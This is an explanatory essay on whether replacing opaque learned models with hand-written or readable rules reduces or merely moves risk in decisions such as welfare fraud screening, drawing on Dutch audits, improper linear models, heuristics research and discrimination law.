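# Hand-Written Rules and Learned Models: Does Replacing One with the Other Reduce Risk or Move It?

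## Four ways to make a decision, and what it means to move a risk

Benefit offices, banks, employers and courts make large numbers of similar decisions about people. They rarely leave these decisions to one official's discretion and instead write procedures. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), organisations first gave staff structured rules, then had computers follow similar rules, and later turned to machine learning. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in records of past cases, and the developer need not specify which factors to use or how to combine them. The resulting procedure is called a learned model. Learned models range from those simple enough to work through by hand to those far too complex for that.

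Complex models attract distrust because nobody can read them, and a common remedy is to replace them with hand-written rules. But readable rules can also cause harm. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a rule short enough for anyone to read to score students for checks on their grants. It had three criteria: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule contributed to indirect discrimination that went unnoticed for over ten years. Indirect discrimination is the legal term for a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Does replacing a model with rules reduce the risk, then, or only move it?

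### One office, four ways to choose

Suppose a city pays welfare benefits and cannot check every claim. It has to choose which ones to look into.

One way is to rely on expert judgment. Caseworkers read the applications, weigh the details in their heads and flag the ones that worry them. Amsterdam worked this way for years. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city's staff flagged around 7 percent of the people on benefits.

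The office can use a hand-written rule. It might give a claim two points if the declared income changed recently, one point if another adult lives at the address and one if a document is missing, and then check every claim with three points or more. People choose the criteria, points and cut-off from experience, policy or guesswork, without calculating them from how past claims turned out.

A readable learned model can look much like a set of hand-written rules, but a fitting procedure sets its numbers. Amsterdam built one to do the first screening of applications, which caseworkers had done before. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant to produce a risk score, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that developers choose because people can follow how it reaches a score. Other readable forms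 include short lists of if-then rules and points systems small enough to memorise.

Rotterdam used an opaque learned model between 2017 and 2021, which Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The model fed 315 inputs into 500 decision trees. Each tree was a branching series of up to nine questions and corrected for the mistakes of the trees before it. The city ranked every recipient by the combined score and referred people in the top 10 percent for investigation. The model was opaque because nobody could hold all 500 trees in mind, though anyone could follow a single one. Secrecy can also make a model opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts a model as a black box if it is either too complicated to comprehend or proprietary.

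Psychologists use "mechanical prediction" for any fixed formula that combines information, which includes all four of these methods except expert judgment. "Interpretable by construction" covers hand-written rules and readable learned models, because they are built to be readable without an explanation added afterwards.

### Training, targets and errors

Training is the step in which a computer sets a model's numbers from past cases. Rotterdam's developers started with people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and a program worked out which patterns separated the two groups. The characteristics that go into a model, such as age or neighbourhood, are its features. The recorded outcome that it has to predict is its target. For a readable model, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the whole step as one minimisation.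 The computer looks for the model f that makes

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f)

as small as possible, within any fixed limits on the model's form. The loss measures how badly the predictions miss the recorded outcomes, the penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, and C expresses how much accuracy the developers would give up for readability. Take away the penalty and the limits, and nothing stops the computer from returning 500 trees.

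What a model is trained to predict is seldom exactly what the office cares about. Welfare fraud generally means an intentional misrepresentation or omission. But Gilman, writing about the United States in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that before the pandemic most of what was called welfare fraud came from honest mistakes with complex regulations, or from theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers. A model trained on such records would partly predict who struggles with forms.

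The records also have gaps, because an office learns whether a claim was wrong only if someone investigated it. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Amsterdam's training data came from past investigations, so more than half of its cases were labeled "investigation worthy", compared with the roughly 7 percent that caseworkers flagged in practice.

A score becomes a decision when an office sets a cut-off and flags the claims that score above it. Suppose a city has 10,000 claims, of which 500 contain a real problem. The city flags 1,000 claims, and 200 of them have the problem. The other 800 are false positives, which the office investigates needlessly. The 300 problem claims it didn't flag are false negatives. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false positives but miss more problem claims, and lowering it would do the reverse. Only a score that better separates the two kinds of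 claim can reduce both errors. Caseworkers and hand-written rules make both kinds of error too, though an office that never built a dataset may never have counted them.

How much each error matters depends more on its effect on people's lives than on statistics. In Amsterdam, a flag let investigators demand bank statements, summon the person to meetings and visit the home, though it did not stop anyone's benefit. With those harms in mind, the city chose to compare groups by their false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. In the invented city, the share is 800 out of 10,000, or 8 percent. The false positive rate instead divides by only the people whose claims were in order, which gives 800 out of 9,500, or 8.4 percent. The difference is small here, but it can be large when problem claims are common.

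### Who wrote it and who can read it

People who call for rules in place of models often have two separate complaints at once: that a machine chose the criteria, and that nobody can understand the result.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, draws the most useful distinctions about who writes the rules. Software can apply rules that people have already laid down, imitate judgments that people made in the past, or apply rules that a computer derived from outcomes. Imitation falls between hand-written and learned rules, because the model's weights are set by data but the data are people's opinions. Amsterdam's model belongs at least partly in this category, since its labels came from earlier investigations and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. People also choose the target, the data and often the features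 of every learned model, so authorship is a matter of degree.

How easy a rule is to read doesn't show whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it. Rudin describes a three-rule list that predicts who will be arrested again using only age and the number of past crimes. It looks like a rule of thumb that somebody wrote, but an algorithm found it in data. Rules written by people can also be hard to follow. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) propose a minimum test of understanding, in which a person must be able to work through the procedure in their head from inputs to outputs. A benefits code with hundreds of interlocking exceptions fails that test even if officials wrote every line.

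EU law distinguishes AI from other software mainly by who wrote the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat that the AI Act should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The distinction is imprecise, because the guidelines count expert systems as AI even though they draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists encoded.

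"Replace the model with rules" can therefore describe quite different changes.

| The switch | Who sets the criteria and weights | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque learned model to hand-written rule | Data before, people after | Not before, usually after |
| Opaque learned model to readable learned model | Data before and after | Not before, but after |
| Readable learned model to hand-written rule | Data before, people after | Before, and usually after |
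| Expert judgment to hand-written rule | People before and after | Not before, usually after |

Evidence for one of these switches is not evidence for the others. Rudin argues for readable learned models over opaque ones. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) supports that argument with Swiss data on jobseekers, where a model of the same type as Amsterdam's predicted nearly as well as the best opaque ones. Neither shows whether an office's own staff would choose good weights.

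Selbst and Barocas also insist that being able to read a rule is not the same as knowing why it is the way it is. The reasons can be unclear even for hand-written rules, which were written by people one could ask. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which rank veterans above households with particularly heavy rents. That order of priority is easy to read, but officials rarely made their reasons explicit when they settled on it, and those reasons are especially hard to recover afterwards.

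### Reducing a risk and moving it

Three risks matter for the comparison. The first is wrong decisions, both false positives and false negatives, weighted by the harm they do. The second is unequal burdens, where errors or investigations fall more heavily on one group than on another, whatever the total. The third is that no one can explain a decision or answer for it. This last risk applies to hand-written rules as well as opaque models. In discussing software that only applies rules people wrote, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that software of any kind tends to disperse responsibility, because the decision seems to come from nobody.

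A switch reduces a risk if less of the harm occurs among all the people the process affects, compared with what the institution did before and over a long enough time for slow effects to show. It moves a risk if roughly as much harm remains but comes from a different source, affects different people or arrives later. Both judgments require a comparison with earlier practice. Amsterdam made a testable comparison of this kind in the Dutch government's algorithm register when it defended its model as treating most groups more equally than the existing process did. Claims such as "the model is biased" or "the rule is transparent" do not compare the new process with the old one.

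An example shows how a risk can move from one group to another. Suppose 2,000 of the invented city's claimants are migrants and 8,000 are not, and the 800 false positives include 320 migrants (16 percent of migrants) and 480 others (6 percent of non-migrants). The city adjusts its method until the split is 160 and 640, so that both shares are 8 percent. This closes the gap, which is a gain, but the city still wrongly investigates 800 people. Now suppose the 160 extra errors among non-migrants all fall on the 1,000 lone parents in that group. If their share was 6 percent before, it is now 22 percent. This opens a wider gap than the one the city closed, and a comparison of only migrants and non-migrants would miss it.

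A risk can also move to the choice of criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that people argue largely about the target when a computer fits the weights, and about how each criterion should count when they write the rule themselves. An office that drops a model with a badly chosen target relies instead on its own beliefs about who cheats. It may also lose a check, since a model has a measured accuracy against its target and a hand-written rule may not have one.

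The risk can also move to the staff who apply the rule. Someone has to fill in the fields, and a field can be too crude for the case. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warns that when staff make the final choice among flagged cases, their conscious or unconscious biases can re-enter. It therefore wants institutions to judge the whole process, not just the algorithm.

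Finally, harm can move to a later date. A fixed rule may suit the claims made when it was written but fit worse as benefits, rents and households change. If an office retrains a learned model on cases the model selected, an early imbalance can grow with each round.

Moving a risk can be useful even when it doesn't reduce the number of errors. If a named committee chooses the criteria instead of a model learning them from a dataset, claimants have somebody to argue with. That makes the institution more accountable, but it should not describe the change as a gain in accuracy.

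### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical theory can show when a crude rule should predict about as well as a fitted one, and how a criterion can act as a proxy for group membership, but it cannot show how often real offices meet those conditions. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and these comparisons measure wrong decisions directly. Benchmarks do the same for readable and opaque models, but most use static datasets. Rudin and colleagues stress that such datasets leave out the work of finding and fixing faults in the data once people can see what a model is doing.

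Neither sort of comparison shows what happens when a caseworker sees the score but can ignore it. To find that out, researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to work with a rule, a model or neither.

Audits examine systems in use, and what they can establish depends on the records auditors get. Holstege and colleagues had aggregate figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, so they could compare how often the Dutch rule marked different groups as high risk. Braun and colleagues had Rotterdam's model, code and training data but no accuracy figures for separate groups. They could test whether women got higher scores than men, but not whether investigators found fraud among women more often. Amsterdam went further before its pilot by having investigators re-examine the applications its model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out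 which flags were right.

Banking, aviation and the expert systems of earlier decades have records long enough for delayed harms to surface, though many things besides the decision method changed in those years. Proposals to build advanced AI itself from readable code have to rely more on argument. Inquiries and court cases are the best source on who could explain a decision and who was held responsible for it. Because they begin with something that went wrong, they can show how a rule or a model fails but not how often.

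## Theory: why crude rules can predict as well as fitted ones

In the 1970s several American psychologists found that weights calculated from past cases often didn't predict much better than weights that somebody guessed, and that the reasons were mostly mathematical.

### Improper linear models

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a model "proper" if a procedure such as regression sets the weights to fit the outcome as closely as possible. It is "improper" if the weights come from anywhere else, such as intuition or a random draw. The best-known improper model is unit weighting, which gives every predictor the same weight. The modeller first standardises each predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise a test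 score out of 800 would outweigh a grade out of 4. After that, the modeller only has to decide whether each predictor should raise or lower the prediction.

Dawes tried this on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He predicted their later faculty ratings from their entrance test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. He measured success by correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although he could compare the two for only 23 students. Regression weights calculated on half the students and tested on the other half reached 0.38, while equal weights reached 0.48.

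The table gives the average correlations with the outcome in the five studies that Dawes summarised. For the random weights, he and a colleague drew 10,000 sets per study and fixed only the signs in advance.

| Prediction task | Judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
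| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Invented values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The formulas behind the second column of figures never used the outcome. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) took the judgments 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, and fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's judgments. Of these formulas, 86 percent predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist they were fitted to. Even when he built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 percent did better.

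Goldberg's explanation was that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. The formula keeps the judge's general policy and drops the random variation. The average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, and averaging all 29 psychologists' judgments did better, at 0.35. Such a formula also keeps any mistake that the judges make consistently, which is a concern for models like Amsterdam's, whose labels came from earlier investigations.

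Random weights did about as well overall as the formulas fitted to the judges. So the judges' weighting added little, and they mostly contributed by knowing whether each predictor raised or lowered the outcome. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

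### How little the weights matter

Call the weighted sum with the best possible weights the best composite. For any other weighted sum of the same predictors,

correlation with the outcome = the best composite's correlation with the outcome × the correlation between the two composites

The equation holds because the best composite's errors don't correlate with any of the predictors. If they did, different weights would predict better. Any other weighted sum of the same predictors therefore correlates with the outcome only through its correlation with the best composite.

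Take two standardised predictors that correlate with each other at 0.5, with best weights w₁ and w₂. The correlation between an equally weighted sum and the best composite is then

(w₁ + w₂) × √(0.75 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₁w₂))

For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this is the square root of 0.75/0.76, or 0.993. The last column below assumes that the best composite has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.

| Best weights | Equal weights' correlation with the best composite | Equal weights' correlation with the outcome |
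|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.497 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.454 |
| 0.8 and −0.3 | 0.619 | 0.309 |

Giving two predictors equal weight when one should have nine times the weight of the other reduces the correlation by about a tenth, while counting a predictor in the wrong direction reduces it by more than a third. The choice of predictors and their signs therefore matters more than the weights.

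However, the right sign can be hard to choose. In the last row, the second predictor on its own has a weak positive correlation with the outcome (about 0.07), so a sensible person would give it a positive weight. Its best weight is negative only because it corrects for something in the first predictor, which makes it what psychologists call a suppressor variable. Giving it an equal weight with the correct negative sign would raise the correlation with the best composite from 0.619 to 0.786, but leaving it out would raise it to 0.929. This supports the advice in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) to discard any predictor whose direction is in doubt.

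Wainer also tried to prove that equal weights lose little in general. He assumed k uncorrelated predictors with true weights spread between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that using 0.5 for all of them would lose less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome on average. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, point out that he miscalculated this loss, though they still thought his conclusion tenable. The correct average over that range is k/48, which with three predictors is a modest but not negligible 6 percent or so of the variance.

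The case for equal weights is much weaker when predictors correlate negatively. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, showed that when two predictors have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture only about 12 percent of the variance in the best composite. He argued that negative correlations are normal when someone chooses among serious options, because nobody deliberates over an option that is worse in every respect, and the remaining options are good in one way and bad in another.

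Stillwell and Edwards give an example with eight imaginary cars, each with random scores on four attributes. Four cars drop out because another car beats them on every attribute. For a buyer whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, equal weights pick the wrong car from the remaining four, and the buyer loses 17 percent of the value, even though the totals from the equal and true weights correlate at 0.90. A benefits office that ranks all its claims will usually avoid this problem, but an office that first approves the clear cases and scores only the doubtful ones may not.

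### Why small samples favour fixed weights

So far we have assumed that the best weights are known. In practice, a fitting procedure has to estimate them from a limited number of cases, and because of sampling error, a different sample would give different estimates. A procedure that fits chance patterns in its sample overfits, and it predicts new cases less well than the ones it was fitted to.

Fixed weights have no sampling error because nobody estimates them from data. Stillwell and Edwards quote the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who added that equal weights, unlike estimated ones, can never reverse the true order of importance of two predictors. Equal weights introduce some bias, an error that more data won't remove, but have zero variance. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a post on the blog Minimally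 Sufficient, describes equal weights as an extreme form of regularisation, the practice of constraining a model's weights so that they don't fit the data too closely.

In the two-predictor example, if the best composite correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, it explains a quarter of the variance and the rest is noise. By a standard approximation, each extra weight regression estimates adds about the noise variance divided by the number of cases to its mean squared error. When the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, equal weights explain only 0.3 percentage points less of the variance, and regression needs about 230 cases to do better. When they are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 4.4 points and regression does better after about 20 cases. If the hand-written rule gives a predictor the wrong sign, regression would do better with almost any dataset.

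Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats unit weights on new data. His table fits this fairly well. Regression did clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for 11 predictors, but equal weights did slightly better in the studies of grades, which had 90 students for 10 predictors.

Fitting weights takes far more data when outcomes are very noisy. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites an estimate by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that an analyst choosing among 50 assets would need about five centuries of data before calculated weights reliably beat equal shares. At Dawes's ratio, a linear model with the 315 inputs that Rotterdam used would need roughly 4,700 to 6,300 past cases. A large city may well have that many investigations on file, but a small town probably won't.

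### Rules that stop at one reason

Unit weighting ignores the weights. Another family of rules, known as fast and frugal heuristics, ignores most of the predictors as well. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed the best-known one, take-the-best, for deciding which of two things scores higher on some outcome. It works as follows:

1. Convert each predictor to yes or no, and rank the predictors by validity. A predictor's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it differs.
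2. Check the most valid predictor. If the two things differ on it, choose the one with the "yes" and stop.
3. If they don't differ, go to the next predictor. If none is left, guess.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates a one-reason rule with homelessness in American cities. Rent control was the most valid predictor, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. For the same reason, it incorrectly picks New York over Chicago.

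Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the main test in 1999, on 20 datasets that covered outcomes such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The datasets had between 11 and 395 cases and between 3 and 19 predictors. They fitted each method on half the cases and tested it on the other half. This was fairer than the earlier studies, which tested only regression on new cases. Regression was the most accurate on the cases used for fitting. On new cases, take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by unit weighting and then regression. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that take-the-best used an average of 2.4 predictors per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

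These datasets were small, and in theory regression predicts poorly from small datasets. In the homelessness data, the researchers had also reduced numerical predictors to "above or below the median", which discarded detail that regression could have used. Take-the-best gets its ranking of predictors from data, so by the definitions used here it is a readable learned model. Its success therefore doesn't show that an official could have written down the right order unaided.

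Critics too have argued that the rule looks simple only because someone else has already done the hard calculation. Gigerenzer and colleagues partly answer this with an even cruder rule called Minimalist, which checks predictors in random order and needs only their signs. It predicted new cases nearly as well as unit weighting and regression. They also found, when predicting the populations of German cities, that ranking predictors by simple validity worked better on new cases than the ranking that had been optimal on the old ones.

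Another objection is that linear regression was a weak method to compare against. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger methods, including a neural network, on the same city problem. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than the other methods. Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves report that a Bayesian network, which models how the predictors depend on one another, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average across the 20 datasets.

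Their broader reply is that the useful question is where each rule works. They proved that no linear model can beat take-the-best when each predictor's weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Only 4 of the 20 datasets had that structure. The reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it is little help to an office, which would need data to find out which kind of problem it had.

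The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises a different problem, which it leaves unresolved. Studies since Paul Meehl's in the 1950s have found that experts rarely beat formulas, while the heuristics researchers hold that people judge well with simple rules. Part of the conflict disappears because, in the contest with regression, a computer applied take-the-best identically every time. The rule's better performance there is not evidence that an unaided caseworker would do as well.

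### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Machine-learning researchers have a more general version of the same idea. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the lowest achievable. Rudin and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who suggested that this set is large for many problems. They cite a result by Semenova and others that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain readable models. Roughly, if good models fill a large region of the space of possible models, and simple models are scattered throughout that space, some simple models are probably good.

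Noise makes the region larger, as the equation for composites shows. An equally weighted composite that correlates at 0.908 with the best composite loses about 18 percent of the variance the best one explains. If the outcome is very predictable and the best composite correlates with it at 0.9, the loss is 14 percent of the total variance. If the outcome is noisy and that correlation is 0.3, the loss is 1.6 percent. With a margin of 2 percent, the equally weighted model therefore belongs to the Rashomon set only in the noisy case. Fraud, reoffending and job loss are closer to the noisy case.

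The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists, but somebody still has to find it. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, focus almost entirely on that search. A language model proposes yes-or-no medical criteria, statistical checks on patient records accept or reject them, and each accepted criterion counts for one point. The weights are as crude as Dawes's, although data helped to choose the criteria. On eight clinical prediction tasks, the resulting checklists separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as more flexible readable models.

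### Where the theory stops

All of this assumes that each predictor has the same direction of effect whatever the values of the others. Mild interactions do little harm. In the ellipse study in Dawes's table, the true values came from multiplying features together, and equal weights still reached 0.97 because more of any feature always meant a higher value. But a points list can't handle an interaction that reverses a predictor's direction unless its author writes the combination in. For example, a second adult at the address might suggest an error when the claimant reports living alone, but an accurate claim when the claimant reports a partner. Neither a positive nor a negative weight would be right in both cases.

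Images and text are an extreme case. In an image, for example, a single pixel isn't evidence for or against anything, so there is no basis for choosing the sign of its weight. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently do better on both, and claim only that most methods perform about equally well on tables of meaningful variables.

Harford argues that crude rules hold up better as conditions change because nobody has tuned them to a pattern that may not last. But if a benefit reform reverses what a criterion indicates, a fixed rule will keep counting it the wrong way.

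No weighting can make up for badly chosen predictors. Harford gives the example of a model that predicts marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria. In most of the studies behind unit weighting, researchers or experienced professionals had already picked sensible variables. We can't tell from the mathematics whether the staff of a benefits office would pick equally well.

The theory also deals only with overall accuracy. Two scores can be almost equally accurate and still flag different people. Suppose both scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.908, as in the second row of the weights example. If an office flags the top tenth of claims, only about 70 percent of the people it flags with one score would also be flagged with the other. If the office switched scores, the remaining 30 percent would no longer be checked, and an equal number of other claimants would be checked instead.

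## Theory: how a simple rule can discriminate without naming a group

When an office changes how it makes decisions, it also changes who is affected by its errors. The errors can mainly affect one sex or ethnic group even when the rule does not include sex or ethnicity.

### Indirect discrimination in law

A neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. Under EU law, the institution can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found indirect discrimination in Spanish pension rules that treated part-time workers differently. The rules referred to working hours and not to sex, but more than 80 percent of Spain's part-time workers were women.

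US law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, which dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. Barocas and Selbst (2015) set out its three steps for the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. The claimant shows that a practice disproportionately affects a protected group, the employer answers that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the claimant can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. Barocas and Selbst (2014) warn in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that the business-necessity step favours learned models, because courts accept practices that predict job performance and developers build the models to find predictors of it. By the same logic, an employer could struggle to defend a hand-written criterion that nobody had checked against performance.

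### Three routes to a discriminatory rule

A rule can discriminate through a criterion that correlates with group membership. The software company Evolv found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also be a proxy for race, and Evolv left it out. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept it. The case is hard because distance does help predict who will quit, and there is no agreed way to decide how strongly a criterion must correlate with race before it matters, or how useful it must be to justify the harm. The Dutch student-grant rule raises the same problem because one of its criteria is distance to the parents' address.

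A rule can discriminate because its target is badly chosen. An employer who wants "good" staff has to define "good" as something measurable, and each definition can affect protected groups differently. The records may also reflect old prejudice, for example if managers gave disabled workers lower ratings for the same work. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes. Doctors miss cases that blood tests would reveal, so the model underestimates the risk for everyone, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race in the model did not correct this, because the fault was in the outcome it predicted.

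A simple rule can discriminate because it leaves out relevant information. Many employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may indicate little about the skills the job needs. They overlook capable people who studied elsewhere, and this is more likely to happen to members of some protected groups, who attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed information would correct many of these mistakes, but it costs money to collect, while the name of a university is free.

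### What writing or reading the rule can fix

Writing the rule by hand removes none of these problems by itself. A manager who has watched long-distance commuters resign may well choose commuting distance as a criterion without any data. An official who lists the signs of fraud from memory draws on past investigations, as a model trained on them would. A short rule also usually leaves out more information than a model does. Writing the rule by hand does prevent a computer from finding a proxy that nobody had thought of. It also requires someone to approve each criterion, though people can also reject criteria that a computer finds, as Evolv did with one.

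A reader can see which criteria the rule uses, but will recognise a proxy only if they already know or suspect that it correlates with a group. A bad target is harder to see, since a list of criteria and points need not mention a target. The rule doesn't show what information is missing, so someone has to look at the people it got wrong to find out.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested how well people spot proxies in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, and showed them predictions from a simple weighted-sum model deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. About three in five participants also saw a chart of how much each feature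 raised or lowered the prediction.

The chart made participants rate the model as less fair when the profile listed gender, but did not significantly change their ratings when it listed the university. In both cases, participants with a chart accepted fewer women, perhaps because it gave them a reason to agree with the model. People without charts recognised the unfairness of the university version only after the researchers told them both that the model was biased and which colleges were mostly female. Participants who had charts as well as this kind of disclosure also accepted more of the disadvantaged applicants. The participants were paid online workers who weren't deciding on real loans, so trained officials might do better. But a women's college is fairly easy to recognise as a proxy once someone points it out, and many criteria in benefits rules are less obvious.

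Checking whether a rule discriminates requires data on who belongs to which group, and an office may not be allowed to hold them. Holstege and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on age or gender. The AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but lawyers are still unsure how the two laws interact. In practice, a European office can check a rule for differences between men and women much more easily than for differences between ethnic groups.

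### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model of simplification

A numerical example illustrates the effect of missing information. Suppose a training programme is meant to admit people who will finish it. Applicants with a feature x, such as relevant work experience, finish 90 percent of the time, and those without it finish 50 percent of the time. Among applicants with the same value of x, group membership makes no difference to the finishing rate. In group A, 80 percent have x, and in group B only 40 percent do, so the average finishing rate is 82 percent for group A and 66 percent for group B.

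Now the programme adopts a simpler rule that leaves out x. If the groups are the same size, the rule gives everyone the overall average of 74 percent. This underrates qualified members of both groups by 16 points, since their true chance is 90 percent. While the programme used x, knowing someone's group would have added nothing. Without x, adding group membership to the rule reduces the mean squared error of its estimates by a sixth, so the programme has a reason to treat the groups differently. The rule then gives members of A 82 percent and members of B 66 percent, which underrates qualified members of A by 8 points and qualified members of B by 24.

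Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this happens quite generally. Their model has the following parts:

- **Applicants.** Each has a set of features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Their true value to the decision-maker depends only on the features.
- **Disadvantage.** The better a combination of features is, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 40 among people with x and 20 to 60 among people without it.
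- **Simplification.** A rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell its true average. The rule counts as simple if at least one cell mixes people of different value, and if every cell fixes some features and leaves the others open, as a short decision tree does.
- **Efficiency and equity.** The decision-maker accepts people from the top of the ranking. Efficiency is the average true value of those accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

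"Simplicity Creates Inequity" proves that every simple rule can be strictly improved. Some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable no matter how many people the decision-maker accepts, and is both more efficient and more equitable for at least one such number. The paper also proves that if a simple rule leaves out group membership, adding it always makes the rule more efficient and less equitable.

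The table applies both results to the training programme, with 500 applicants from each group and 500 places.

| Rule | Success rate of those accepted | Share from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore x and draw lots | 74% | 50% |
| Ignore x and accept group A first | 82% | 0% |
| Draw lots among the people with x | 90% | 33% |
| Accept members of B with x first, then draw lots among everyone else | 78% | 62.5% |

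Using x alone raises the success rate above the lottery's but admits fewer people from B. So the common intuition that a cruder rule can be better for a disadvantaged group has some merit. The rule in the last row beats the lottery on both counts because it picks out the qualified members of B. The general proof uses the same idea, moving some strong members of the disadvantaged group up the ranking or some weak members of the advantaged group down.

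An institution may not be able to use the improved rule. In the table, every qualified member of B gets a place, while an equally qualified member of A has a 37.5 percent chance. Discrimination law often forbids this difference in treatment if the groups are defined by ethnicity or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow such differences partly because some forms of disadvantage, such as coming from a poor region, are lawful to consider. In other cases, the improvement requires splitting people with identical features at random. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but not that it is lawful or much better. The better rule may also be harder to understand. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that methods for making models fairer often transform the inputs until they lose their original meaning.

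The result about adding group membership is more worrying in practice. The paper connects it to American "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in employer callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One main interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' criminal records relied more on race to guess who had one.

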